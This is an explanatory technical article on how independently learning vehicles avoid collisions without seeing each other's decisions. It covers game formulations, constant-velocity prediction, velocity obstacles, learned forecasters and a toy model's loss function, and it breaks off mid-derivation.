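# Collision avoidance among independently learning vehicles that cannot observe each other's decisions

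## What does it mean that the cars cannot observe each other's decisions?

Several vehicles, such as cars, drones or small wheeled robots, share a space. Each has its own destination and steers with a controller it has learned from experience. A vehicle can measure the others' positions and speeds, but it doesn't receive their plans by radio, and no central computer assigns turns.

Engineers first approached the problem without learning. In the 1990s, roboticists worked out geometric rules such as velocity obstacles, which exclude every velocity that would lead to a collision if the others kept their current velocities. *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2016) replaced the hand-written rule with a neural network trained in simulation. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner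 and colleagues, 2025) greatly increased the amount of training, simulating 1.6 billion km of driving in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors. In its simulator, Gigaflow, a single network drives every car, cyclist and pedestrian. Work since then has mostly varied this method. *SHRED* (2026) gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians separate dynamics and rewards, and *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) adds as little as 30 minutes of recorded human driving.

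*Autonomous particles* (Andrejić and Vanchurin, 2023) describes the whole problem in a few equations, using a much smaller model. It simulates 50 cars on an empty square without roads, each with its own tiny neural network that learns while the car drives. This toy model is useful because every car has perfect readings of the others' positions and velocities, so bad sensors cannot be the cause of anything that goes wrong.

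### Two cars on a narrow road

Two cars are heading towards each other on a road with room for one and a half, so one of them has to pull onto the verge. Car A's sensors show that car B is currently 40 metres ahead, in the middle of the road, moving at 10 metres per second. B's controller is working out how to steer and brake next, but A can sense that movement only once B has begun it. A's sensors never detect the causes of that movement, which are B's controller, B's destination and, if B is still learning, whatever its last encounter changed in it.

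Researchers differ slightly on what a vehicle can sense about the others and what stays hidden. Chen and colleagues describe a robot by five numbers that all the others can measure (two for position, two for velocity, one for its radius) and four that only the robot itself has (two for its goal, one for its preferred speed, one for its heading). A car's heading is visible from outside, though, and later systems treat it as sensed. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) trained cars on a detailed map of Tartu, Estonia, and gave each car the position, speed, orientation, length and width of the nearest 63 objects within 100 metres. Cars in Gigaflow also observe the others' positions and speeds, but not their acceleration, goals or driving style.

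In the Tartu simulation, "driving style" includes how heavily a car is penalized for hitting another vehicle. Each car's penalty is drawn at random between zero and a fixed maximum. The car's own controller takes that number as an input, but no other car can sense it. So B may have a penalty close to zero, and its current position and speed might not reveal this.

A cannot observe B's next decision, but this matters less than not knowing B's controller and goal, which connect B's decisions over time. A single unseen decision hardly matters in the Tartu simulator, which advances in steps of 0.1 seconds and lets a car brake at up to 4 metres per second squared. If B brakes that hard, then after one step it is two centimetres short of where a steady speed would have put it, and A can already sense the change. After twenty steps, or two seconds, B is eight metres short.

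A situation similar to the narrow road arose when Sisask and colleagues tested their cars in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. One of their cars would pull out to pass the vehicle in front while a car controlled by CARLA came the other way. Both braked in time, but then neither did anything to clear the road. Better sensing would not have helped, because the team's controller already got every vehicle's position directly from the simulator.

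Sensing is worse on real roads, and other road users' decisions are still hidden. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that an automated car has no direct access to other road users' intentions, goals or planned manoeuvres. It has to infer them from motion, context and the traffic rules.

### How a car learns

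A controller, or policy, is the function that turns what a vehicle senses into a decision, meaning the movement it is about to make. In this field, the controller is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. A loss function scores how well the vehicle is doing with a single number, where lower is better, and training is the process of reducing this score. A reward is the same kind of score with the sign reversed, usually summed over time.

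Gradient descent is the standard way to shrink a loss: calculate how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, then move every weight a little in the direction that lowers it. In the notation of Andrejić and Vanchurin, car $\alpha$ has weights $\vec{Q}_\alpha$ and a loss $H_\alpha$, and each learning step changes the weights by

$$d\vec{Q}_\alpha = -\eta_\alpha \frac{\partial H_\alpha}{\partial \vec{Q}_\alpha},$$

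where the learning rate $\eta_\alpha$ sets the size of the step. Every symbol carries the index $\alpha$. The car adjusts its own weights to lower its own loss, and no term in the rule adjusts anyone else's.

In reinforcement learning, a controller acts and collects rewards, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely. Andrejić and Vanchurin describe their cars as solving a reinforcement learning problem, although each car only lowers its loss one time step ahead and never adds up rewards over a journey.

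In independent learning, every vehicle adjusts its own controller from its own experience and treats the others as part of the environment, as it would wind or a slippery surface. The problem is that this environment keeps changing, because the other vehicles are learning too. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) traces the term "independent learners" to Claus and Boutilier in 1998.

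In self-play training, copies of one controller drive all or most of the simulated vehicles. *TerraZero* (2026) explains that this is useful because the traffic becomes more competent as the controller improves, so the practice gets harder without anyone designing harder scenarios.

Centralised training with decentralised execution is a compromise in which the algorithm may use information from all the vehicles during training, including the movements they have just chosen, but each vehicle afterwards acts on its own sensors alone. The central part is often a "critic", a second network that takes in the full situation and every vehicle's actions and estimates how well things will turn out. The critic is not used after training. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2025) calls this the dominant approach in current research and notes a drawback, that somebody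 has to run central infrastructure while the vehicles train.

### The problem as a game

The formal name for this situation is a partially observable stochastic game. Recent driving papers such as *TSC* (2026) and *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) define it similarly. There are $N$ vehicles, numbered $i = 1, \dots, N$. At time step $t$, the traffic is in a state $s_t$, which contains everything that matters, whether or not the vehicles can observe it. Each step runs as follows.

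- Vehicle $i$ receives an observation $o_i^t = \Omega_i(s_t)$, the part of the state that its sensors pick up.
- Its controller $\pi_i$ chooses an action from that observation, $a_i^t \sim \pi_i(\cdot \mid o_i^t)$. The choice may involve chance.
- All the vehicles act at once, and the traffic moves to a new state $s_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_1^t, \dots, a_N^t)$.
- Vehicle $i$ collects a reward of its own, $r_i^t$, whose size depends on the state and on what all $N$ vehicles have just done.

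The objective of vehicle $i$ is to make its expected total reward large:

$$J_i(\pi_1, \dots, \pi_N) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_i^t\right],$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

The cars cannot observe each other's decisions in the sense that each car's results depend on actions and controllers it cannot see. The next state and the reward of vehicle $i$ depend on every vehicle's action, but its controller receives only $o_i^t$. This input does not include the others' current actions because all the controllers choose at the same time. The total $J_i$ also depends on all $N$ controllers, but vehicle $i$ can adjust only its own and cannot inspect the others.

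The 50 toy cars fit the scheme, with a loss in place of the reward. The state consists of every car's position, velocity and destination, and the weights of all 50 networks. Each car observes the relative positions and velocities of the others and the way to its own destination. Its action is its velocity at the next time step, $t + \varepsilon$. Andrejić and Vanchurin would like each car to evaluate its loss at $t + \varepsilon$ too, but that requires the other cars' positions then, which depend on decisions it cannot observe. Each car therefore estimates those positions.

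A toy car's weights also change at every time step. The car runs its network once, uses the result to update the weights, and runs the network again to get the movement it makes. Even if a rival had copied the network one step earlier, its copy would be outdated. In this respect the toy is harsher than Gigaflow or the Tartu system, whose developers tested finished controllers that no longer learned.

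Memory can recover some of what the sensors miss. A controller that keeps a record of the last few seconds can distinguish a car that has been slowing down from one that was crawling all along, and on the narrow road that difference may be the only clue to which car is giving way. Amato notes that, in theory, a controller that reacts only to the present observation can be arbitrarily worse than one that uses the whole history. Still, some controllers do without memory. Gigaflow's network has none, and of the two networks that Sisask and colleagues trained, one has a memory and the other takes in only the current moment.

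Finding the best controllers exactly is infeasible at any realistic size. Even if all the vehicles share a single reward, which makes the problem easier by aligning their interests, the number of candidate solutions grows doubly exponentially with the length of the encounter. In a minimal version of the narrow-road example, each car has two possible movements and two possible observations at each of five time steps. A car can then have 31 different histories, and a controller chooses a movement for each, so there are $2^{31}$, or about two billion, possible controllers for one car and nearly five quintillion pairs. Amato gives the formal result that this shared-reward problem is NEXP-complete, which puts it in a far harder class than planning for one vehicle with a full view.

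When two cars have separate destinations, there is also the problem of which one should give way. The crash is avoided if either car does, but each arrives sooner if the other gives way. No amount of computing can settle this, because the equations do not determine which car should yield.

### Three degrees of independence

Researchers use "independent" and "decentralised" for quite different arrangements, and a collision rate measured under one of them is weak evidence of the rate under another.

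The toy cars are an example of the strict case, in which separate networks learn side by side. Each of the 50 cars has its own 754 trainable numbers and learns from its own encounters. The cars never exchange weights, plans or records, during learning or after it. Amato points out that vehicles have to learn this way where no simulator or other central place for training exists. The toy cars do, however, have the same architecture, loss function and learning rate, and they update at the same time. The existing mathematical guarantees for independent learners assume the same algorithm and simultaneous updates, and they no longer apply when either is missing.

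Being unable to observe each other's decisions matters less when the cars run copies of one network. In Gigaflow, a network with six million weights drives up to 150 road users in each simulated world and learns from the experience of all of them. The copies exchange nothing while they drive, but Amato counts such sharing as centralised training because they pool all their experience in training. On the narrow road, A still cannot sense B's decision, but A's weights have been trained in many encounters with the same network that is making it. Chen and colleagues assume this kind of similarity, which they call reciprocity. Both robots follow the same policy, so the main uncertainty left is the other's goal and preferences. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues instead randomise the driving styles, so the network has to cope with copies of itself that behave quite differently from it.

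An algorithm's name does not indicate which case applies. "Independent PPO", for example, is a popular method that extends proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, to many agents. Amato observes that its standard implementations, which produced its impressive results, have all the agents share a network.

Public roads will increasingly carry fleets built by different companies. Vehicles within a fleet may well run copies of one controller, but different fleets do not train together, and their networks, rewards and safety checks can all differ. PlusAI (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, reports that its driving software practices difficult encounters through self-play. This gives the truck no practice against a competitor's software. PlusAI also reports that a separate layer checks the software's proposed trajectories for collisions before the truck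 commits to one.

In drone racing, the training arrangement can affect how often drones collide. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a single policy trained in four-drone races. In simulated races against varied opponents, with up to eight drones, it had 50% fewer collisions than policies trained alone or independently. Because the comparison combines those last two groups, it doesn't show how much of the gain came from training with other drones and how much from sharing a network.

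## How can a car estimate where the others will be next?

A car that cannot observe the others' decisions can still estimate where they will move next. In *Motion Planning Among Dynamic, Decision-Making Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Everett, Chen and How (2018) list possible assumptions about the others' motion, from crude to realistic. The crudest is that the others are stationary, which relies on the car replanning quickly enough. A better one is that they keep their current velocity. The most realistic is that they are decision-makers whose velocities can change at any moment. In that case, even with their decision rule, a car cannot predict their motion exactly without their destinations, which it doesn't have.

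### Standing still or carrying on

Andrejić and Vanchurin write the two simple assumptions as equations. Car $\alpha$ needs the position $\vec\rho_\beta$ and velocity $\vec u_\beta$ that each other car $\beta$ will have one time step $\varepsilon$ from now. The zeroth-order estimate leaves the other car where it is:

$$\vec\rho_\beta = \vec r_\beta(t), \qquad \vec u_\beta = \vec v_\beta(t).$$

The first-order estimate moves it along:

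$$\vec\rho_\beta = \vec r_\beta(t) + \varepsilon\,\vec v_\beta(t), \qquad \vec u_\beta = \vec v_\beta(t).$$

A car can estimate where another vehicle will be next by assuming that it will keep its present speed and direction. This is called the constant-velocity estimate. The 50 toy cars use it only for learning, where the loss that adjusts their networks' weights depends on the estimated next positions. The networks' inputs are calculated from present positions and velocities.

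If the other car accelerates or brakes at a steady rate $a$, its true position after a time $t$ is $r + vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2$. The constant-velocity estimate has only the first two terms, so its error is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,a\,t^2.$$

If a car brakes at 4 m/s², an estimate that assumes it keeps a constant speed is off by 2 centimetres after a tenth of a second, 2 metres after one second and 18 metres after three. (The last figure applies only if the car was initially travelling at 12 m/s or more, since a slower one would already have stopped.) The error grows with the square of the time, so predicting ten times as far ahead makes it a hundred times as large.

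The zeroth-order estimate is wrong by the whole distance the other car travels, so over short times it is much worse than the first-order estimate. At 12 m/s, it is off by 1.2 metres after a tenth of a second. But if the other car brakes steadily to a standstill, the two estimates are equally wrong at the moment it stops. For example, a car braking from 12 m/s at 4 m/s² stops after 3 seconds, having travelled 18 metres, while the zeroth-order estimate puts it at 0 metres and the first-order estimate at 36.

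In the toy model these errors are tiny. The top speed is one unit of length per time step, so even a car that reversed its velocity within a step would end up only one unit from its estimated position, and the cars are 260 units long. The problem is the short horizon, which is how far ahead a controller predicts or plans. A car needs at least 260 steps to travel its own length, but its estimate covers only one. It therefore has almost exact estimates of the other cars' next positions, but none of where they will be once a turn has had time to take effect.

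A car could also use a higher-order estimate that assumes the others' acceleration is constant. The error then comes only from changes in acceleration. But the car has to measure the others' acceleration, and a brief tap on the brakes looks like the start of a full stop. Andrejić and Vanchurin suggest training a separate network to improve the estimates. They also point out that cars with interconnected networks would not need estimates, because they could use each other's actual next positions.

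### Two cars at a crossing

Suppose car A is at (0, 0), driving in the $x$ direction at 10 m/s, and car B is at (30, −28), driving in the $y$ direction at 10 m/s, with distances in metres. Their paths cross at (30, 0). B will get there after 2.8 seconds and A after 3.0.

If both keep their velocities, the squared distance between them is

$$d(t)^2 = (30 - 10t)^2 + (10t - 28)^2.$$

It is smallest where its derivative is zero, which gives $20t = 58$, or $t = 2.9$ seconds. A is then at (29, 0) and B at (30, 1), so their centres are $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.4, metres apart. Cars are nearly 2 metres wide, so they collide.

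The constant-velocity estimate gives almost three seconds' warning, enough for either car to stop. If A brakes at 3 m/s², it stops after 16.7 metres, well short of the crossing, and B drives through. If B brakes instead, it stops 11.3 metres short and A drives through. But two cars with the same controller and the same estimate may well both brake. A then stops at (16.7, 0) and B at (30, −11.3), and neither crosses.

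Neither car's estimate would make it release the brake before stopping. Both cars slow at the same rate, so A always has exactly 2 metres further to go than B, and the predicted gap stays at 1.4 metres while they are moving. Once they have stopped, each car predicts that the other will stay still, so the road looks clear. If both then pull away at 3 m/s², B reaches the crossing about 0.23 seconds before A, which is hardly better than the 0.2 seconds they started with.

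The estimate would have worked well for either car if the other had not been reacting to the same estimate.

### Velocity obstacles

With velocity obstacles, the geometric rule from the 1990s, a vehicle makes the same calculation for every velocity it might choose. If $\vec p$ is B's position relative to A, and $R$ is the sum of their radii, the velocities that A has to avoid are

$$VO_{A|B} = \{\vec v : |\vec p + t(\vec v_B - \vec v)| < R \ \text{ for some } t > 0\}.$$

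A picks the velocity outside this set that is closest to the one it would prefer.

When both cars do this, they can oscillate. Suppose each car at the crossing is a disc with a radius of 1.5 metres, so that $R = 3$, and can change speed instantly but not steer. With B at 10 m/s, the obstacle excludes speeds for A between about 9.25 and 12.4 m/s, so A slows to 9.25. B does the same calculation, finds that its excluded speeds run from about 8.05 to 10.8 m/s, and speeds up to 10.8. Either change alone would have prevented the collision. When the cars next measure each other's velocities, B is fast enough for A to return to 10 m/s, and A is slow enough for B to do the same. Both do, which puts them back on a collision course. At ten updates a second, each cycle widens the predicted gap by only about 11 centimetres.

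Chen and colleagues mention such oscillations as a known fault of one-step rules. Their system damps them by averaging the other robot's velocity over the last half-second.

Van den Berg, Lin and Manocha fixed the rule itself in 2008 with the reciprocal velocity obstacle (RVO). Each vehicle does half of the avoiding and assumes that the other will do the rest. A takes the average of its current velocity and one outside the velocity obstacle. At the crossing, A slows to 9.6 m/s and B speeds up to 10.4 m/s, leaving the required gap of 3 metres. Neither car goes back to 10 m/s at the next update, because each tests a change twice as large as the one it would make. To return to 10 m/s, A has to test 10.4 m/s, which still leads to a collision.

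Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance (ORCA), published by van den Berg and others in 2011, extends the idea to many neighbours. For each neighbour, A works out $\vec u$, the smallest change in their relative velocity that would avoid a collision within a chosen horizon, and takes on half of it. The permitted velocities are those with

$$\left(\vec v - (\vec v_A + \tfrac{1}{2}\vec u)\right)\cdot \vec n \ge 0,$$

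where $\vec n$ is the direction pointing straight out of the obstacle. Each neighbour rules out everything on one side of a straight line. From what is left, A takes the velocity closest to its preferred one.

All this depends on the other car making its half of the correction. If B stays at 10 m/s while A slows to 9.6, the gap is 2.2 metres, and A has to correct again at every update. ORCA also needs accurate positions, velocities and shapes. In *Deep-Learned Collision Avoidance Policy for Distributed Multi-Agent Navigation*, Long, Liu and Pan (2016) list seven parameters that someone has to set, and warn that ORCA robots block one another in very symmetric scenes unless the horizon is carefully chosen.

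The method can fail even with exact measurements. Everett, Chen and How (2021), in *Collision Avoidance in Pedestrian-Rich Environments with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran ORCA with a five-second horizon, and more than half of the runs with ten robots had a collision. They attributed this to numerical issues. Making every robot's radius 5% larger in the calculation reduced the collisions, but more robots got stuck.

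### Learning the rest of the encounter

Chen and colleagues kept the constant-velocity estimate for one second and trained a neural network to cover everything after that. The network is a value function, which estimates how well things will go from a given situation, in this case how soon the robot will reach its goal. Its inputs are the robot's own state and the five numbers it can measure about the other robot, which do not include the other robot's goal.

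To choose a movement, the robot extends the other's averaged velocity one second ahead. It then tries 35 velocities for itself, 25 of them fixed in advance and 10 random, and takes the one with the highest

$$R(s, a) + \gamma^{\Delta t \cdot v_{\text{pref}}}\, V(\hat s_{t+1}, \hat{\tilde s}^{\,o}_{t+1}).$$

Here $R$ is the immediate reward, which includes a penalty for coming too close; $\Delta t$ is the one-second step; $v_{\text{pref}}$ is the robot's preferred speed; and $V$ is the value of the situation one second later. Hats mark estimates.

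The network can estimate an arrival time without being given the other robot's goal because it was trained on random goals by minimising squared error, which pulls an estimate towards the average. So for a given arrangement of positions and velocities, $V$ approximates the average outcome over all the goals the other robot might have. Unlike the constant-velocity estimate, which covers only one possible future, this average covers many, but it doesn't show which one is happening.

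Chen and colleagues first trained the network on 500 paths generated by ORCA, then had two simulated robots, both using the network, practise against each other. In random encounters between two robots, the average delay compared with driving straight to the goal was 0.46 seconds with ORCA and 0.27 with the network. With eight robots, the delays were 0.96 and 0.54 seconds. The network only handles pairs, so in a group the robot calculates a value for each neighbour separately and picks the movement whose lowest value is highest.

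The one-second step later turned out to be a weakness. Everett and colleagues, who had all worked on the original system, explain that training didn't converge if the step was much shorter or longer, although there was little theoretical reason for one second. In one of their examples, the value function correctly favours one way around another robot, but the collision check penalises that route because it assumes the other robot will hold its velocity for the whole second. The robot therefore drives straight on, which is safe but slow for both, even though a cooperative neighbour would probably have made room for it to go around.

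Their new controller has no such step and maps what the robot measures directly to probabilities for 11 combinations of speed and turn. To handle any number of neighbours, it uses a recurrent network, which reads them one at a time, as seven numbers each, and updates a fixed-size summary. It reads the farthest neighbour first and the nearest last, so that the nearest has the most influence on the summary. The network reads neighbours at a single moment, rather than a sequence of moments as recurrent networks often do, so it doesn't give the robot a memory.

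With up to four robots, a version of the old method was slightly faster. In groups of six, eight and ten, the new method failed a third to a quarter as often. It succeeded in more than 95% of cases, while the old method fell below 80%, mostly because robots got stuck. Part of this gap could be because the old network considered only the three nearest neighbours. But Everett and colleagues also trained the new method with the same network layout and the same limit, and it still did much better in crowds. The most likely cause is therefore the old method's constant-velocity step, since in a crowd some robot is nearly always about to change velocity.

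Long and colleagues had already removed the list of neighbours. Their network takes a laser scan of 360 distances, one per degree, and the robot's preferred velocity, and outputs a change in velocity. It never has to identify a particular robot or forecast its path, but it does receive an estimated velocity for every point, which the system computes by matching each scan with the previous one. The network was trained on random scenes in which ORCA, with exact information, had chosen the velocity. It therefore learned to reproduce ORCA's choices from the scan and inherited ORCA's assumptions about the other robots.

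It is hard to tell from these papers whether raw sensor data works better than a list of tracked neighbours. Everett and colleagues compared their controller with a later laser-based one, DRLMACA, in 100 encounters between four robots. When the robots had a radius of 0.5 metres, DRLMACA had collisions in 69% of encounters and their own controller in 1%. With a radius of 0.2 metres, the figures were 8% and 0%. But DRLMACA had trained with robots of a single size, the version they tested did worse than its developers had reported, and their own controller received the other robots' exact positions and velocities.

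### Forecasts learned from recorded traffic

Many road vehicles still use an explicit forecast. One module, the predictor, estimates where everyone else will go, and another, the planner, chooses a path that avoids them. Modern predictors are neural networks trained on recorded traffic. They take in a map and a few seconds of everyone's movements, and output several possible paths for each vehicle, with a probability for each path. In Argoverse 2, a widely used collection of 250,000 recorded scenes, the predictor gets five seconds of history and has to forecast the next six.

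The usual score is the distance between the forecast and the path the vehicle took. Predictors may produce several forecasts, typically six, and only the closest one counts toward the score.

The simplest predictors forecast each vehicle separately, which can give the wrong probabilities for what two cars will do together at a crossing. Suppose that in recordings of encounters like the one between A and B, one car always goes while the other waits, and each car waits half the time. Separate forecasts correctly give each car a 50% chance of going first, but multiplying them gives a 25% chance that both go and a 25% chance that both wait, neither of which ever happened in the recordings. A joint forecast instead assigns probabilities to the cars' combined actions, with 50% for "A goes and B waits" and 50% for the reverse.

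Konstantinidis, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *From Marginal to Joint Predictions*, compared several ways of getting joint forecasts from the same basic network. One is to forecast each vehicle separately and then search for the most probable combinations. This did fairly well but was slow, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of vehicles. Six paths each for ten vehicles make about 60 million combinations. Another is to train the network on whole scenes. Changing the training objective alone made most scores slightly worse, and only a more elaborate network clearly improved them.

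The most accurate forecasts came from a generative model, which draws random samples of how the whole scene might unfold. Its best sample missed the vehicles' final positions by 2.01 metres on average, compared with 2.46 for the recombined separate forecasts. But its forecasts contained more collisions between vehicles, at a rate of 1.5%, compared with 0.9% for both the separate forecasts and the best network trained on whole scenes. A planner that receives a forecast with a predicted collision has to plan around a crash that probably won't happen.

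Scoring only the closest forecast also leaves the others uncorrected. The network trained on whole scenes made six forecasts for each scene but learned only from the best one. In one example, where one car has to give way to another, some of the other five forecasts had both cars suddenly reversing or stopping. The generative model's forecasts were more sensible, and in all of them the correct car gave way.

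Separate forecasts are still common. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (2025), a review, describes them as the pragmatic choice because they are easier to scale up and standard benchmarks score each person or vehicle separately. The system *SHARP* (2026) also starts from separate forecasts, but a later stage of its network compares the possible paths of all the vehicles and turns them into a set of consistent scenes.

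### Forecasts that depend on the car's own plan

A joint forecast of the other vehicles still leaves out how they would react to the car using it. If A predicts that B will drive through the crossing, A waits, even if B would have yielded. In dense traffic, the forecast paths can cover all the free space, and the car stops moving. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

The toy cars have a similar limitation. When a car calculates how to change its weights, it treats the estimated positions and velocities of all the others as fixed, so it can't account for the fact that moving left might cause another car to move right.

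A car can address this by forecasting the others separately for each plan it is considering. Car A would forecast what B will do if A goes and what B will do if A waits. *INTERACT* (2026) notes that most existing predictors can't do this because they use only the past. It adapts SMART, a model that generates the movement of traffic step by step, to account for the car's own intended movement. The adaptation requires no retraining, so the model's general accuracy is unaffected.

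This creates a circular problem, because the car needs a forecast to choose a plan and a plan to get the forecast. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (2026), which also builds on SMART, addresses this with a planner that samples many candidate plans, scores each against the other vehicles' predicted response to it, and combines the candidates, giving the better ones more weight.

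Such forecasts can be dangerous when both cars use them, because A may predict that B will brake if A goes, while B predicts that A will brake if B goes. Both predictions can fit the recordings. In recorded traffic, drivers who went first had often already seen the other driver slow down, so going first is associated with the other driver yielding even where it didn't cause the yielding. A car that goes because of this pattern, without waiting for a sign that the other is slowing, is relying on a causal effect that the recordings don't establish.

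### Do better forecasts lead to better driving?

They do up to a point, but the usual accuracy scores are a poor guide to where that point is.

Researchers suspected this before 2025. In *Control-Aware Prediction Objectives for Autonomous Driving*, McAllister, Wulfe and colleagues (2022) simulated a car driving past pedestrians, some of whom stepped into the road. Ordinary training penalises a prediction error about a pedestrian behind the car as much as one about a pedestrian in front. They replaced each pedestrian's true path with predicted ones, measured how much this changed the car's controls, and gave more weight in training to the pedestrians who affected the controls more. Collisions fell from 11 to 1 in 100 runs, although the average forecast error rose slightly, from 2.09 to 2.14 metres. The car also drove about 5% slower, which may account for a little of the improvement. *What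 Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?* (2023) reported a large gap between accuracy on recorded data and driving performance with two planners, one of them based on RVO.

In the most informative test, *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) combined a range of predictors with two planners and ran each pair in 50 difficult scenes from nuPlan, a simulator based on recorded traffic. The simple planner uses only the most probable forecast. The contingency planner prepares a different response for each of several forecasts. The responses all begin with the same movements, so the car can wait to choose until it has seen more. Driving in each scene is scored from 0 to 1, and a collision that is the car's fault makes the score 0.

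| Forecast of the others | Error after 6 s (m) | Simple planner: collisions | Simple planner: score | Contingency planner: collisions | Contingency planner: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0 | 12% | 0.746 | 2% | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 1.95 | 14% | 0.654 | 6% | 0.837 |
| MTR | 2.20 | 12% | 0.697 | 8% | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 2.31 | 16% | 0.697 | 2% | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 2.47 | 14% | 0.585 | 8% | 0.790 |
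| Speed and direction only | 8.22 (one path), 4.00 (best of six) | 18% | 0.697 | 4% | 0.748 |

The bottom row shows the constant-velocity estimate and a variant that adds some turning, braking and accelerating. Constant velocity was off by 8.2 metres after six seconds. By the formula $\tfrac{1}{2}at^2$, a steady acceleration of less than 0.5 m/s² that the estimate ignored would produce the same error, so even in these difficult scenes most vehicles changed their speed only gently. With the simple planner, the constant-velocity estimate scored as well as MTR, a network with 65 million parameters.

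Changing the planner made more difference than changing the predictor. With the simple planner, the car had collisions in 12% of the scenes even when it received everyone's actual future movements. The contingency planner did better with every forecast. It also made better use of the learned forecasts, which all beat the crude one on the overall score. Among the learned predictors, greater accuracy didn't always lead to better driving. MTR-Mini has 86% fewer parameters than MTR and makes slightly larger errors, but the car drove better with it when using the contingency planner.

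A forecast's steadiness also matters. Autobot's forecasts tended to jump from one moment to the next, so the simple planner kept changing its path and the driving was jerky. The constant-velocity estimate was the least accurate forecast but one of the steadiest.

The collision rates are rough because the test used only 50 scenes, so the difference between 2% and 8% is three scenes. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and did not react to the car. Bouzidi and colleagues chose this so that every predictor would face the same traffic, but it means the test can't measure how well a forecast anticipates the others' reactions, which is what A and B need at their crossing.

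Newer work has started to address this. *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction* (2026) trains predictors in a simulation where forecasts affect what happens next, and tracks both collisions and distance errors at every half-second up to six seconds. But the problem is still open. In September 2026, *INTERACT* called the benefit of accurate general-purpose predictors "marginal" for planning among vehicles that react to one another. One reason it gave is that most of these predictors ignore what the car itself is about to do.

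## What should the loss function reward and punish?

A car trained only to avoid collisions could succeed by staying parked, and one trained only to arrive would drive through anything in its way. The loss function has to combine both aims in one number, which fixes how much of one the car will give up for the other. In the toy model of Andrejić and Vanchurin, the loss of car $\alpha$ has three terms:

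$$H_\alpha = \phi_{\alpha 0} + \phi_{\alpha 1} + \phi_{\alpha 2}.$$

The first term of the loss function pulls the car towards its destination, the second pushes it away from nearby cars, and the third punishes it for closing in on them. All three terms use the position $\vec\rho_\alpha$ and velocity $\vec u_\alpha$ that the car will have at the next time step, and its estimates $\vec\rho_\beta$ and $\vec u_\beta$ of every other car's position and velocity, which assume that the other cars keep a constant velocity.

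### The pull towards the destination

For a destination $\vec R_\alpha$ that stays put, the first term is

$$\phi_{\alpha 0} = \vec u_\alpha \cdot \frac{\vec\rho_\alpha - \vec R_\alpha}{|\vec\rho_\alpha - \vec R_\alpha|} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 - |\vec u_\alpha|^2}},$$

with speeds given as fractions of the top speed. The first fraction is an arrow of length 1 that points from the destination to the car. If the car drives straight towards its destination at speed $u$, this part of the loss is $-u$. If it drives sideways the value is 0, and if it drives directly away the value is $+u$.

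The pull depends on the destination's direction but not its distance, so it is as strong at 10,000 units as at 100. If the pull faded with distance, a car that started far enough away would have no incentive to set off. The plain distance $|\vec\rho_\alpha - \vec R_\alpha|$ would produce the same pull, but Andrejić and Vanchurin chose the velocity version because its value stays between −1 and 1 however long the journey is.

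The second part of the loss penalizes speed. It is 1 at a standstill, 1.15 at half the top speed and 2.3 at nine-tenths, and it grows without limit as the car approaches the top speed. It is meant to steady the learning. The network's output passes through a function that caps the speed, and near the cap this function is so flat that adjusting the weights hardly changes the speed. A car driving that fast could still learn to turn, but it would barely learn to slow down.

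The two parts together determine the best speed for a car with nobody near it. Driving straight at its destination, the car has $\phi_{\alpha 0} = -u + (1-u^2)^{-1/2}$. This is smallest where

$$u = (1-u^2)^{3/2},$$

which gives $u \approx 0.56$. The paper describes the term as making the velocity as large as possible, but with the speed limiter included, an undisturbed car does best at 56% of its top speed.

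The formula for the network's output, as printed, narrows the choice further by allowing only speeds between 0.50 and 0.80 of the maximum. A toy car therefore can't stop once it has set off. It can slow down by only about a tenth from its best speed and must otherwise avoid collisions by steering. In real driving, by contrast, the usual way to avoid a collision is to brake and wait.

### The push away from other cars

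The other two terms add up contributions from all the other cars:

$$\phi_{\alpha 1} = \lambda_1 \sum_{\beta \neq \alpha} \frac{1}{r^3}, \qquad \phi_{\alpha 2} = -\lambda_2 \sum_{\beta \neq \alpha} \frac{\vec w \cdot \vec r}{r^4}.$$

Here $\vec r$ is the vector from the other car's estimated position to the car's own, its length $r$ is the estimated distance between their centres, and $\vec w$ is the car's velocity relative to the other. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set how much avoiding other cars matters compared with reaching the destination.

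The formula for $\phi_{\alpha 2}$ is easier to read with the closing speed $c$, the rate at which the gap between two cars is shrinking. The product $\vec w \cdot \vec r$ equals $-c\,r$, so each neighbour contributes $\lambda_2\,c/r^3$. Since Andrejić and Vanchurin set both constants to the same value $\lambda$, a neighbour's total contribution to the loss is

$$\frac{\lambda\,(1 + c)}{r^3}.$$

A neighbour that stays at a constant distance adds $\lambda/r^3$ to the loss, and one approaching at a closing speed of 1 adds twice as much. Two cars that meet head-on at their best speeds close at about 1.13. Once they have passed and are driving straight apart, $c$ is −1.13 and the bracket is slightly negative, so the loss rewards each car a little for being close to the other. This effect is probably unintended, but it does no harm because the cars are already separating.

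Learning depends on the gradient of the loss, meaning how steeply the loss changes when the car's next velocity changes. That velocity also determines the car's next position, so two effects add up:

$$\vec g = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla_{\rho} H_\alpha + \nabla_{u} H_\alpha.$$

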